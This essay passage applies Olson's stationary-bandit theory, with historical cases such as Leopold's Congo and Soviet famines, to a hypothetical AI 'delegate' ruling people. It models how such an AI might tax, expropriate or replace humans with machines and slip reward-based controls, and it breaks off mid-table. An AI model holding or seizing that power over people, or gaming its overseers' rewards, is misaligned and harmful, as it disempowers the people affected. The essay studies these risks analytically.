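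A defender of Olson could reply that this was roving banditry. The companies held their concessions for only 14 years, and by 1905 they had almost exhausted the rubber. *The legacy of Rubber*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the Free State as a corporate entity designed to maximize short-term revenue. The men who ran the trading posts had even shorter horizons, since they signed two-year contracts, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rubber, Africa*. They earned a 2 percent commission on the rubber they shipped and had to pay for any shortfall themselves. They had no financial reason to care whether the vines or the villagers survived after they left.

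This explains the agents' behavior well, but Leopold's less well. The contracts gave Abir its rights for 30 years and Anversoise for 50. Leopold owned the whole colony, and it's hard to think of a ruler with a more encompassing claim. He could have given the agents longer contracts, or paid them for keeping villages productive. He may not have known everything they did, but his state lent them soldiers, and Lowes and Montero say that the state allowed and encouraged violence that it objected to in principle.

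Even a patient owner might have hurried to sell. Wild rubber was scarce and expensive in the 1890s, but competition from plantations in Asia was coming, and prices fell sharply after 1910. An owner who saw this coming would have sold as much as possible while the price was high. It is harder to know whether Leopold foresaw this. If he did, the destruction was a sensible long-term plan for someone who valued the Congolese only for their rubber.

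The companies also removed the main restraint on a stationary bandit, which is that people produce less when he takes too much. Sentries enforced the quotas with rifles, so the companies did not have to leave villagers a share to keep them working, and this kept rubber coming for more than a decade. The companies also had a stake in only part of what the villages produced. They lost no revenue when a cassava field went to weeds, at least until the men who should have been tending it were too weak to find rubber.

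To measure the lasting damage, Lowes and Montero compared people who live just inside the old concession borders with people just outside. Officials had drawn the borders around river basins when Europeans knew little about the interior, so villages on either side were probably similar beforehand. In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people inside had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling, in a region where the average was around five. They were about 26 percent less wealthy, and women and children were about nine percentile points lower in height for their age. The results hold when Lowes and Montero leave out places within ten kilometers of the border, and the differences at the concession borders are larger than those at the edges of most other major river basins.

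Part of the explanation seems to be political. The companies killed or replaced chiefs who would not enforce quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in Gemena, a town near the border, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools. People from these villages were also more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned to rely on each other. The comparison leaves out harm that Leopold's rule did on both sides of the border, so the total damage was probably greater.

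A permanent government did not do much better, so short contracts were not the whole problem. Belgium took over the colony in 1908, and two years later King Albert I announced that Belgium no longer exploited a country to excess. But Van Oost and Henriet's *After Red Rubber* quotes the campaigner E. D. Morel, who saw "no change whatsoever". Over the following decades, the Belgian state invested little in the north and forced people to grow cotton, coffee and oil palms. It also ran campaigns against sleeping sickness, and missionaries opened schools. The state's long-term stake in the colony's labor gave it a reason to fight a disease that killed workers, but no reason to let them choose their own crops.

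### The Soviet tax system and the famine

Communist rulers expected to rule indefinitely, and they claimed an even larger share of what people produced. In *Power and Prosperity*, published in 2000 after his death, Olson explained how Stalin in effect taxed people's first hours of work very heavily and their last hours lightly. The state seized land and capital and set basic wages so low that people could barely live on them, then offered bonuses and piece rates for extra work.

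Suppose a worker produces 10 an hour. Under a flat tax of 50 percent, she works eight hours, pays 40 and keeps 40. The state then taxes the first eight hours at 75 percent and any further hours at 20 percent. She is now much poorer if she stops after eight hours, and she can keep 8 for each additional hour, so she works ten. She produces 100, pays 64 and keeps 36. Output has risen by a quarter and revenue by more than half, but she has less to live on and two fewer hours to herself.

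Stalin's system is a serious problem for the idea that protecting output protects people, because it let him tax heavily without discouraging work as much as an ordinary autocrat would. Olson believed the system explained how the Soviet Union became a superpower. He also thought its heavy dependence on its managers eventually destroyed it, though that took decades.

In the countryside, the state forced peasants into collective farms and set quotas for the grain they had to deliver. Many peasants killed their animals to avoid surrendering them, and the number of horses fell by about half in five years. In 1932 and 1933 a famine killed between five and nine million people, mainly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia. The government exported more than 1.5 million tonnes of grain in 1932, and in January 1933 it ordered officials to prevent starving peasants from leaving Ukraine and the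 Kuban region.

Historians disagree about how far Stalin intended the famine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, in *The Years of Hunger* (2004), argued that he did not set out to starve people. They blamed brutal and misguided policies combined with a bad harvest, and wrote that the government lowered its quotas and sent some relief, though far too little and too late. In *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* (2021), Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian found that more people died where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, even among districts in the same province. They calculated that bias against Ukrainians could explain up to 92 percent of the famine deaths in Ukraine.

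Neither account is reassuring about rulers with a large stake. If Davies and Wheatcroft are right, Stalin's stake didn't stop him from causing the deaths of millions of taxpayers by mistake. If the government singled out Ukrainians, it may have thought that breaking their resistance mattered more than the lost harvests, as Mobutu thought that holding on to power mattered more than his roads. A defender of Olson's argument could fairly say that the famine was bad for production and that a better-informed ruler who cared only about revenue would have avoided it. But such a ruler would still have had no objection to the wage system, because it worked as intended.

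The Chinese famine of 1959–1961 killed tens of millions of people. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (2015), found that death rates were higher in rural regions that produced more food per person, which a simple shortage does not easily explain. Officials set each region's deliveries according to how much food they expected it to produce, and took a larger share from the more productive regions. When the harvest fell short, they could not adjust the amounts in time, so people in the regions most useful to the state were the most likely to starve.

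### Famine and infant mortality under different governments

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. He reasoned that free newspapers report hunger early, so the government knows about it, and that politicians who have to win elections have a strong incentive to respond. Sen remarked that famines kill millions of people but "they don't kill the rulers", and he thought that democracy made rulers bear some of the consequences. Elections create a kind of shared vulnerability, because a president who will never go hungry may still lose office because others are hungry. Autocrats have less to fear, since Olson found that determined ones could stay in power while inflicting terrible suffering.

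India is Sen's main example. A famine in Bengal killed around three million people in 1943 under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence, despite several severe droughts. Critics think his general claim is too strong. In *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009), Olivier Rubin examined food crises in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Whether these crises count against Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine and how well a democracy has to function for his claim to apply. If any democracy that lets people starve counts as not functioning, no evidence could refute his claim. But none of the three crises came near the scale of the Soviet and Chinese famines, so the weaker claim, that democracies avoid the worst famines, looks sound.

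Sen did not think this settled which system kept more people alive. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze compared ordinary death rates in India and China. In the mid-1980s, 12 of every thousand Indians died each year, compared with 7 of every thousand Chinese. At China's rate, about 3.9 million fewer Indians would have died each year. Over eight years, the difference added up to more deaths than the whole Chinese famine caused. Newspapers cover famines and governments fall because of them, but ministers rarely lose their jobs when children die of diarrhea in ordinary years.

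Research on infant mortality is similarly mixed. In *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006), Michael Ross found that democracies spent more on health and education, but that the spending did little or nothing to reduce deaths among infants and young children. He thought the money went mostly to people who were better off. Earlier studies had found more benefit from democracy partly because they left out autocracies that did not publish figures, some of which had good health records.

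Masayuki Kudamatsu (2012) made a more precise comparison in *Has Democratization Reduced Infant Mortality in Sub-Saharan Africa?* He used surveys from 28 countries, in which mothers listed all their children, to compare babies born to the same woman before and after her country became democratic. This removes most differences between families and between countries. Infant mortality fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 12 percent, after democratization. The likely cause was better public health care, not higher incomes. This suggests that elections made governments do something for babies that a growing economy had not done by itself.

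The two findings are compatible. Democracy may have helped in Africa in the 1990s, when many clinics were in a terrible state and voters could demand basic improvements, without helping much on average elsewhere. On this evidence, elected governments are clearly better at preventing mass starvation, and they seem modestly better at keeping infants alive.

### Growth under secure autocrats

Defenders of Olson's argument can point out that people also die of poverty and that some secure autocracies have reduced it faster than almost any democracy. China is the most important case. The World Bank and a Chinese government research center reported in *Four Decades of Poverty Reduction in China* (2022) that the number of people living on less than $1.90 a day fell by close to 800 million. Infant mortality dropped from roughly 50 per thousand births in 1980 to about 6 in 2020. Olson expected rapid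 growth under a dictator to last only one or two rulers, but China's has continued under several.

These gains are large, and they matter whatever the government's motives. People are much better off when their children survive, they have enough to eat and they can read. Health and education also raise output, so a ruler with a long-term stake has a reason to provide them. The Communist Party allowed a great many people to become much richer, which suggests that such a stake is worth something.

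But the timing doesn't fit the theory very well. Life expectancy in China rose from around 40 or less in 1949 to about 65 in 1980, mostly under Mao, before the economy took off. Vaccination, basic rural medicine and primary schools probably contributed most of this gain. Mao also caused the famine. The party had secure power and a claim on the whole economy during both one of the fastest improvements in health ever recorded and one of the worst disasters, so a theory that relies on those two conditions can't predict which to expect.

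Growth also came with harms that output does not measure. From about 1980 to 2015, China's government limited most couples in the cities, and many elsewhere, to one child, partly to raise income per person. Preventing a birth could count as a gain when judged by output per person. Officials enforced the limit with fines and sometimes with forced abortions and sterilizations.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the party's stake in output. Its leaders' parents and children lived in the country and breathed its air. The leaders also had reason to worry about unrest, and many had joined the party because they wanted to end poverty. An AI delegate that valued only revenue would have none of these motives, so the record of human autocracies probably gives too favorable a picture of life under one.

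## Whether the stake still protects people once machines produce

However badly the slaveholders, Leopold and Stalin treated their subjects, they needed people to pick the cotton, collect the rubber and bring in the grain. A ruler who could get the same goods from machines would lack even that reason for restraint.

### States that need their people

Governments need more from people than taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens fairly well largely because they could not function without them. Governments had reason to build schools because they needed educated workers, and to extend political rights because they needed motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police force, and they may refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow him.

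AI could remove this dependence without anyone planning it. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and an army buys autonomous weapons because its rivals have them. Once AI earns most of the country's income, the government can fund itself with taxes from AI companies, and once machines do the policing, it can break up a protest without worrying whether officers will obey. Elections might continue, but the government would risk less by ignoring the voters.

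Kulveit and colleagues think people might live comfortably in such a world, and even grow richer, while nearly all economic activity served purposes other than theirs. In a worse version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Even then, entertainment might be almost free, because producing it would take cheap machine thinking rather than expensive farmland.

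By late 2026, AI had advanced furthest in software, where it wrote a large share of new code. People still did most of the world's paid work, and no government got most of its tax revenue from AI.

### What oil states suggest

Some governments, called *rentier states*, get their income from a resource such as oil and not from taxing what their people produce. An ordinary government builds schools and courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax, while an oil state can get by with enough roads and pipelines to move the oil to a port. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments and companies that earn their money from AI will have incentives similar to those of a rentier state.

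One example given is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence, because unmined minerals produce no income, and Leopold's rule, Mobutu's rule and civil war could explain the country's poverty on their own.

Drago and Laine also cite a better comparison, by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

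Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by what each ruler feared. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar, which gave him good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. Robinson's dictators also feared their subjects, but they responded by not building roads. Fear of revolt can therefore lead a ruler to provide public goods or to withhold them, and an AI delegate would have no rebellion to fear. Drago and Laine expect even human autocrats to fear revolt much less once they have AI surveillance and cheap drones.

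The argument from oil has a gap, however. Suppose a school costs $1 million and adds $4 million to output, and the ruler who pays for it takes 40 percent of output. His share is $1.6 million, so he gains $600,000 whether or not he also owns an oil field. A ruler who cared only about income would build the school even if he had oil, so one who doesn't must have some other reason. Robinson suggests that oil makes power more valuable, so the ruler has more to lose if educated citizens turn against him. The ruler may also not bother to set up a tax office when oil already brings in plenty of money. Neither reason would apply to an AI that was secure in power and could collect taxes at almost no cost.

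In another respect, the comparison with oil understates the threat to people. An oil well takes up little land and doesn't do jobs such as teaching, driving trucks or writing contracts, so people's work remains about as useful as before. AI would compete with people for those jobs and could also use their land and electricity.

Researchers also disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised* (2008), criticized the usual measure, resource exports relative to the size of the economy, because it can be high just because war or bad government has ruined other industries. When they instead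 measured how much countries had in the ground, they no longer found a curse.

Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. After about 1980, they found, oil did help dictatorships survive. That makes sense, because oil can free a government from relying on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. The curse is probably real in this narrower form, but it has many exceptions.

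Norway is the best-known exception. Its government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and has saved over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and a critical press, long before it found oil. Oil made its politicians less dependent on people's taxes, but they still needed people's votes. Norway is therefore an encouraging example for countries that can still dismiss their governments when AI starts to fund them, but much less so for people living under an AI delegate.

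The Gulf states are a harder case for Olson. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, roughly nine out of ten residents are foreigners. Citizens pay no income tax, and the state gives them free schooling and health care and often a well-paid government job. Migrants do most private-sector work. For decades, employers could stop many of them from changing jobs or leaving the country under the sponsorship system known as *kafala*, although Qatar loosened these rules in 2020.

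If rulers protected people mainly for their output, the migrants should have been the ones to benefit. But employers can easily replace a migrant with another from abroad, much as planters in Saint-Domingue could buy another slave. The rulers also depend on the citizens' loyalty and share family ties, religion and history with them. So how well people live can depend on their other ties to the ruler and how easily they can be replaced, as well as on how much they produce. An AI might have no such ties to anyone, and it could manufacture machines to replace human workers.

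### When people's work is worth less

The earlier illustration shows how quickly a ruler's interest in people can fade. It assumed potential output of 20√G, where G is the amount of public goods. We can replace the 20 with a, which stands for how much people's work is worth. The autocrat still taxes at one-half, so he keeps (a/4)√G − G. One more unit of G brings him a/(8√G), which equals its cost of 1 when √G is a/8. He therefore spends a²/64 on public goods, collects a²/32 in tax and is left with a²/64.

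| Value of people's work (a) | Ruler spends on people | Ruler keeps | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 3.13 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

When people's work loses nine-tenths of its value, the ruler cuts spending on them by 99 percent, because each unit of public goods now adds less to output. He would still spend on things that machines also need, such as power lines and keeping order, but machines have no use for clinics.

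People's work can lose value even if they are as good at it as ever. English handloom weavers were no less skilled in 1830 than in 1800, but their weekly earnings had fallen by more than half, partly because power looms had made cloth cheaper.

Even when a is 2, the ruler makes a small profit from people, so he would have no reason to harm them if they used nothing that he could use elsewhere. But they use land, water and energy. If machines on the same land would bring him more than 0.06 after costs, he gains by giving it to them. When a is 20, the machines would have to bring in more than 6.25. People could lose their protection because their work became less valuable, or because machines became so productive that they would earn the ruler more from the land than even a highly skilled population does.

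A fall in people's share of the economy doesn't by itself prove that a ruler would stop protecting them. A ruler who collects 40 from people and 4 million from machines still wants the 40. He has no reason to give it up until he finds a better use for the resources people need to produce it.

### Replacement in Thompson's model

In Thompson's example, the AI either taxes the trapped people forever or seizes everything and takes what little they produce afterwards. In both cases it relies on them for zinc. Suppose instead that machines could work people's mines and bring the AI R per period, after all costs. Taxing people is worth T/(1 − δ), and replacing them is worth R/(1 − δ). If R is larger than T, replacing them is worth more at every discount factor δ, so the AI does it however patient it is.

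Machines weaken people's position even when R is smaller than T. After seizing everything, the AI no longer has to make do with s, the little that discouraged people produce. It can bring in machines and collect R. So R takes the place of s in Thompson's inequality, and the AI taxes only if:

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

In the earlier example, S was 100, T was 40 and s was 10, and the AI held back if its discount factor was at least 0.67. If machines raise its income in each period after a seizure from 10 to an R of 30, it holds back only if its discount factor is at least about 0.86. People were safe in Thompson's model because output fell after a seizure, and machines can make up for much of that fall.

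Building the machines would cost something, so the AI's patience would also affect whether it builds them. Suppose it has to spend 200 now on machines that will bring in 50 in every later period.

| Discount factor | Tax forever | Seize everything and keep the people | Seize everything and replace the people | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | −50 | Seizes |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 350 | Taxes |
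| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 4,850 | Replaces |

The AI taxes people only if its discount factor is between about 0.67 and 0.93. A less patient AI robs them, and a more patient one pays for the machines. If the machines cost 60 instead of 200, the AI would not tax people at any level of patience.

The extreme patience that Thompson expects of a superintelligent AI is therefore reassuring only while machines cannot earn more than people pay in tax. His self-sufficient AI wanted nothing that people owned, but the AI in this example still wants the mine even though it no longer needs the miners.

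### The reply from comparative advantage

Thompson answers that the AI would have better things to do than make zinc. Suppose that in an hour, one unit of the AI's computing power can either solve 100 engineering problems or produce 50 kilograms of zinc, while a person can either solve one problem or produce 5 kilograms. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two solved problems for each kilogram of zinc it makes, whereas the person gives up only a fifth of one.

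If the AI pays the equivalent of one solved problem per kilogram, both sides gain. The person makes 5 kilograms and earns the equivalent of 5 solved problems, instead of the 1 they would have earned from engineering. The AI gets 50 kilograms by giving up 50 solved problems, whereas making the zinc itself would have meant giving up 100. Even if the AI became a thousand times better at both tasks, it would still give up more solved problems per kilogram it made than people do.

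Tabarrok also argues from history in *AGI will not make labor worthless*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any work that people can.) The incomes of the least skilled workers have risen over the past three centuries, even though growing populations, cities and trade have forced these workers to compete with many millions of people who are better at every task. A brilliant person who took an assembly line job would have to give up those hours of university teaching, so the assembly line still has a place for someone else.

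Tabarrok also points out that machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800, while workers' share of national income has stayed at around 50 to 60 percent. The printing press replaced most of the labor of copying books, and demand for books grew so much that more people became authors. He thinks comparing people to horses, which engines largely replaced, is misleading because people can learn to use new technology, and they will own the AI and spend some of the profits on each other's services.

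According to *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labor's share of income in the United States has fallen by about 19 percent from its peak in 1960. But Tabarrok attributes the apparent decline since the 1990s to statistics that miss benefits such as employer health insurance.

A bigger problem is that earlier machines always left some necessary tasks only people could do. The skilled newcomers in Tabarrok's other example were also people, so their numbers grew slowly and they needed as much food as anyone else. A commenter on his follow-up essay, *What about the horses*, estimated that producing a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000, while starting another AI worker takes about 20 minutes.

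Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that people can live on what they earn. In the example, both sides gain if a kilogram of zinc trades for anything between a fifth of a solved problem and two. If computing power becomes so plentiful that two solved problems are worth less than a slice of bread, the kilogram of zinc will be too. Dillon notes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any particular level. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull a plow, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them. Tabarrok accepts that higher wages are not guaranteed and relies on people being better placed than horses were.

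The standard argument also assumes that each side's resources are fixed. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal trade cloth and wine, and neither can turn the other's workers into more of its own. An AI that controlled people's land and energy could do something similar by diverting them to computers. Suppose that keeping a person alive takes the same resources as running one unit of computing power. The AI can use those resources to get 5 kilograms of zinc from the person or 50 from the computer. It no longer matters that the person gives up less engineering for each kilogram. A commenter on Tabarrok's essay made the same objection. Tabarrok's best reply would be that people own these resources and the AI would have to buy them, but an AI delegate could use them without buying them.

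This conversion is worthwhile only if land or energy limits how many machines the AI can run. If the AI is short of chips, clearing a village will not get it more, so it might as well keep taxing the villagers. People might therefore be fairly safe while the AI was still short of chips, and much less safe once it had plenty but lacked the land or energy to run them.

### What might happen to wages

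Economists' wage forecasts matter here because an AI could tax what people earn. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do any job given enough computing power, and where computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as literature or live performance, does not.

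Computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. Comparative advantage doesn't reserve any of it for people. If only people did some essential task, its output would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, until it was worth assigning computers to that task too. From then on, a worker earns what the computing power needed to replace them could earn elsewhere. If replacing a nurse takes computing power that would otherwise earn $40,000 a year, a hospital will pay a nurse $40,000 a year. Poets and singers can't earn more than their replacement cost either, because it would then be worthwhile to automate their work.

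Labor's share of income falls toward zero because computing power grows and the number of people does not. Restrepo uses estimates that a brain performs up to 10^18 operations a second, so eight billion brains would perform at most 8 × 10^27. If the world's computers reached a hundred times that figure, workers would receive at most about 1 percent of income. He cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54.

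Yet in this model total wages never fall below what they were before AI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make as much as they used to. If that were more than they earn outside, the economy could increase its output by setting up the zone, which is impossible if markets are already using everyone efficiently. So they must earn at least that much outside.

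The proof works only if labor and computing power are the sole scarce resources. A real zone would also need farmland and electricity. If AI could make better use of them, setting up the zone might reduce output elsewhere by more than the workers produced. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of energy and even land. He adds that people own the land, so their wages and rents together would still rise.

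Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion* and are less confident that workers would gain. (Neil Thompson is not the author of the zinc model.) They point out that wages have fallen in the past when machines took over the tasks that required the most expertise. They also worry that the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers no longer received the full value of what they produced. Restrepo's proof assumes a competitive market, so it may not hold for an AI delegate, which would have more power than any of these owners.

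Thompson and colleagues also think that full automation could take a long time, because a machine may be able to do a job long before it can do it more cheaply than a person. They cite an estimate that employing people for tasks computer vision can already handle would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halved every year.

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) includes land in its model and reaches a gloomier conclusion. Each AI that can do any job is effectively another worker, while the amount of land is fixed. Suppose landowners receive 10 percent of income. If the number of workers, including AIs, and the amount of equipment both grow a thousandfold, wages fall by half unless technology improves.

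Better technology could easily offset that for a long time. Barnett argues that it can't do so forever, since even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall toward the cost of keeping the cheapest worker running. When all workers were human, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because people would starve and labor would become scarce. AIs that cost less to run than a person would remove that floor. In January 2025, Barnett guessed that wages had a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within 100. He did not predict starvation, because people might live on investments, welfare or charity.

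Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, thinks scarce land does little to lower wages at present, since only a small share of income goes to natural resources. If there is enough land, adding robots need not make workers poorer, just as population growth need not. He worries more that the equipment people work with will be put to other uses. A van makes a delivery driver productive, but if vans earn more by driving themselves, nobody will provide one for the driver. In a simple version of his model, making robots ten times as productive cuts wages to a tenth of their previous level. To keep wages from falling, the technology that helps human workers must also improve quickly enough.

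Newer work suggests that wages could rise for some time before any such fall. Wages equal output per worker multiplied by labor's share, so if output per worker doubles from 100 to 200 while labor's share drops from 60 percent to 40, wages rise from 60 to 80. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in real wages in the United States between 1954 and 2019. They conclude that more automation should raise wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. But in their model, once labor's share falls far enough, a further fall lowers wages.

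*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a compatible result. As AI becomes a closer substitute for workers, labor's share starts to fall before wages do. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates suggest firms do not easily replace workers with equipment, which is evidence that labor's share might not fall so readily. But those estimates come from equipment that still needed people to run it, so they may not apply to machines that run themselves.

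In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek describes wages rising until automation reaches some threshold, then collapsing suddenly. If he is right, a decade of rising pay would be poor evidence that people's work will remain valuable.

People may always want some things from other people, such as concerts and sport. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows that even a mild preference for these could keep labor's share of income high. Once everyone has all the machine-made goods they could want, they might spend most of their money on the few things that only people can provide. But the essay still predicts that labor's share will approach zero, because other things will also stay scarce, such as natural beaches, and rivals will keep trying to outspend each other on weapons and lawyers. People's time is limited too, and they may come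 to prefer spending an evening on something machines offer instead of a concert.

A taste for human performers would protect people even less from an AI delegate. An AI that wanted zinc, for example, would have no use for concerts. People could still perform for one another and teach each other's children for pay, and they might live well that way. But the AI would gain nothing it wanted by taxing them, so it would have no selfish reason to leave them the land they lived on.

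Trammell points out that full automation could help people by letting a government that wanted to share income share much more of it. Governments today hold back from taxing high earners partly because those earners might work less, but robots don't work less when the government taxes their owners. A selfish ruler could use the same fact to take everything, since Olson's ruler leaves his subjects a share only because they would otherwise stop producing.

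Restrepo's and Trammell's more hopeful outcomes both rely on people keeping a claim to income they no longer earn by working. Land and shares in AI companies could support people comfortably, but only as long as someone enforces their ownership, and under an AI delegate the enforcer would be the AI.

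## Whether an AI's stake could be tied to human welfare

Olson's answer to the greedy autocrat was democracy. He assumed that elected politicians are just as selfish as bandits and will do anything that wins votes, including taxing the whole country to reward their supporters. But those supporters also earn wages, which heavy taxes reduce, so the politicians have a reason to limit taxes. An AI delegate might hold back for a similar reason if people could arrange for it to lose whenever they lose.

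### A ruling majority that works for a living

Olson gives the example of a majority that earns one-third of national income in the market, in a country where tax revenue peaks at a rate of one-third. At that rate, the last dollar an autocrat collects reduces national income by three dollars, which costs him a dollar in tax revenue, so he breaks even. The majority would lose that dollar of revenue and another dollar of its members' own earnings, so it would choose a lower rate.

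A ruling group stops raising taxes sooner if it receives a larger share of national income from all sources. If revenue peaked at a tax rate of one-half, an autocrat would keep raising taxes until the last dollar collected cost the country $2. A majority that earned three-fifths of national income and took another fifth in tax would stop when the last dollar collected cost the country $1.25.

McGuire and Olson proved that a group that earns a large enough share of market income gains nothing by redistributing income to itself, so it takes nothing and provides an ideal level of public goods. They call such a stake a *super-encompassing interest*.

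To see how large the share has to be, suppose that a tax rate t reduces output from 100 to 100(1 − t). Hold public goods fixed and ignore their cost. The ruling group earns a share F of market income, pays the same tax as everyone else and receives all the revenue, so it ends up with:

100(1 − t) × [t + F(1 − t)]

If the group raises the tax by a small amount Δt, it takes an extra 100(1 − t)(1 − F) × Δt from everyone else. Output falls by 100 × Δt, and the group bears a share t + F(1 − t) of that loss. It stops when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

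t = (1 − 2F) / (2(1 − F))

| Group's share of market income | Tax rate | Output | Group gets | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One-third | 25% | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One-half | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A group that earns half of all market income doesn't gain from even the first dollar of tax. It pays 50 cents of that dollar itself, and it loses another 50 cents of income because the tax destroys a dollar of output. The threshold would differ from one-half if taxes discouraged work more or less strongly than they do in this illustration.

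Olson did not conclude that democracies always redistribute less than dictatorships, because a small coalition party or a lobby may represent a tiny part of the country. Dourado found that more democratic countries had both higher taxes and higher spending, so voters don't aim only to keep taxes low.

### When the ruler's earnings come from machines

An AI that owned most of the world's machines could easily earn more than half of all income. According to the table, such an AI should leave people untaxed, but this result assumes a single tax that discourages the ruling group's work as much as everyone else's. An AI delegate could instead tax people and exempt its own machines, which would run just as fast if people were poorer.

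Suppose the machines earn M and people's output is again 100(1 − t). The AI's income is M + 100t(1 − t). M is the same at every tax rate, so the AI does best by taxing people at 50 percent, whether M is zero or a million. It could earn 99.99 percent of the world's income and still tax people at the same rate as an autocrat with no other income. A human majority that could tax only the minority would also choose that rate.

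The AI would tax people less if its machines depended on their work. Suppose that each dollar of lost human output also reduces the machines' output by k dollars, perhaps because technicians keep the data centers running. The best tax rate for the AI is then (1 − k)/2. If k is one-half, it takes 25 percent, and if k is 1, it takes nothing. But k would fall toward zero as machines took over the technicians' work. The AI could also exempt the technicians and tax everyone else.

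### The shareholders of the East India Company

Adam Smith described rulers with outside earnings in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). The English East India Company, founded in 1600 to trade, also collected Bengal's land tax from 1765. Smith pointed out that as Bengal's ruler, the Company ought to have wanted the province to prosper, since its revenue came from there. As a merchant, it wanted to buy Bengal's goods cheaply, and he thought it still behaved like a merchant. He had heard of officials who ordered a peasant to plow up a field of poppies, supposedly to prevent a food shortage, because they had opium to sell and wanted a higher price.

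The shareholders had a stake in Bengal through their dividends. But Smith thought many of them cared little about the dividend and had bought shares mainly for the vote, which helped them get posts in India for their friends. No other rulers, he wrote, could be "so perfectly indifferent about the happiness or misery of their subjects". The officials in India had no lasting tie to the country either, and once they had gone home with their fortunes, they would have lost nothing if an earthquake had swallowed it.

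After famine struck Bengal in 1770, the East India Company used force to keep up its tax receipts. Warren Hastings, who became the Company's governor there, believed that at least a third of the population had died, yet he reported that receipts were higher in 1771 than in 1768.

The case of Smith's shareholders suggests that giving an AI a stake in the economy might not lead it to protect people. The shareholders had a legal claim on Bengal's revenue, but it didn't guide their behavior because they wanted something else more. They also lived thousands of miles away and shared none of Bengal's dangers.

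### Where an AI's stake would come from

Developers could try to train an AI to want some quantity, such as people's incomes, to increase. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that nobody yet knows how to reliably make AI systems pursue the goals people want. An AI trained to raise incomes might learn to care about the published statistics rather than the incomes themselves. If developers did have a reliable method, they could use it to make the AI want people to live well. Creating a stake through training therefore doesn't avoid the problem of giving an AI good goals, although incomes are easier to measure than how well people live.

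People could instead reward the AI when they were better off, for example by giving it more computing power. This could work on an AI with almost any goal, because almost every goal takes computing power. But a reward motivates the AI only if it can't get the same thing without earning it. An AI delegate that controlled the data centers could give itself the computing power. For the reward to work, someone else would have to be able to withhold the computing power, and an AI under that constraint would be less powerful than a delegate.

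An AI may also have a stake because it needs something for another purpose, as Thompson's AI needs zinc for paperclips. Nobody has to enforce such a stake, so it could survive under a delegate. But people can't choose what the stake covers. The AI needs the zinc but not the miners' health, and it may find a way to do without the miners.

### What to reward

If people could still decide what the AI received, they would have to choose a measure of human welfare to base it on, and each measure would give the AI a different way to cheat.

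| The AI gets a share of | It gains by | It could cheat by |
|---|---|---|
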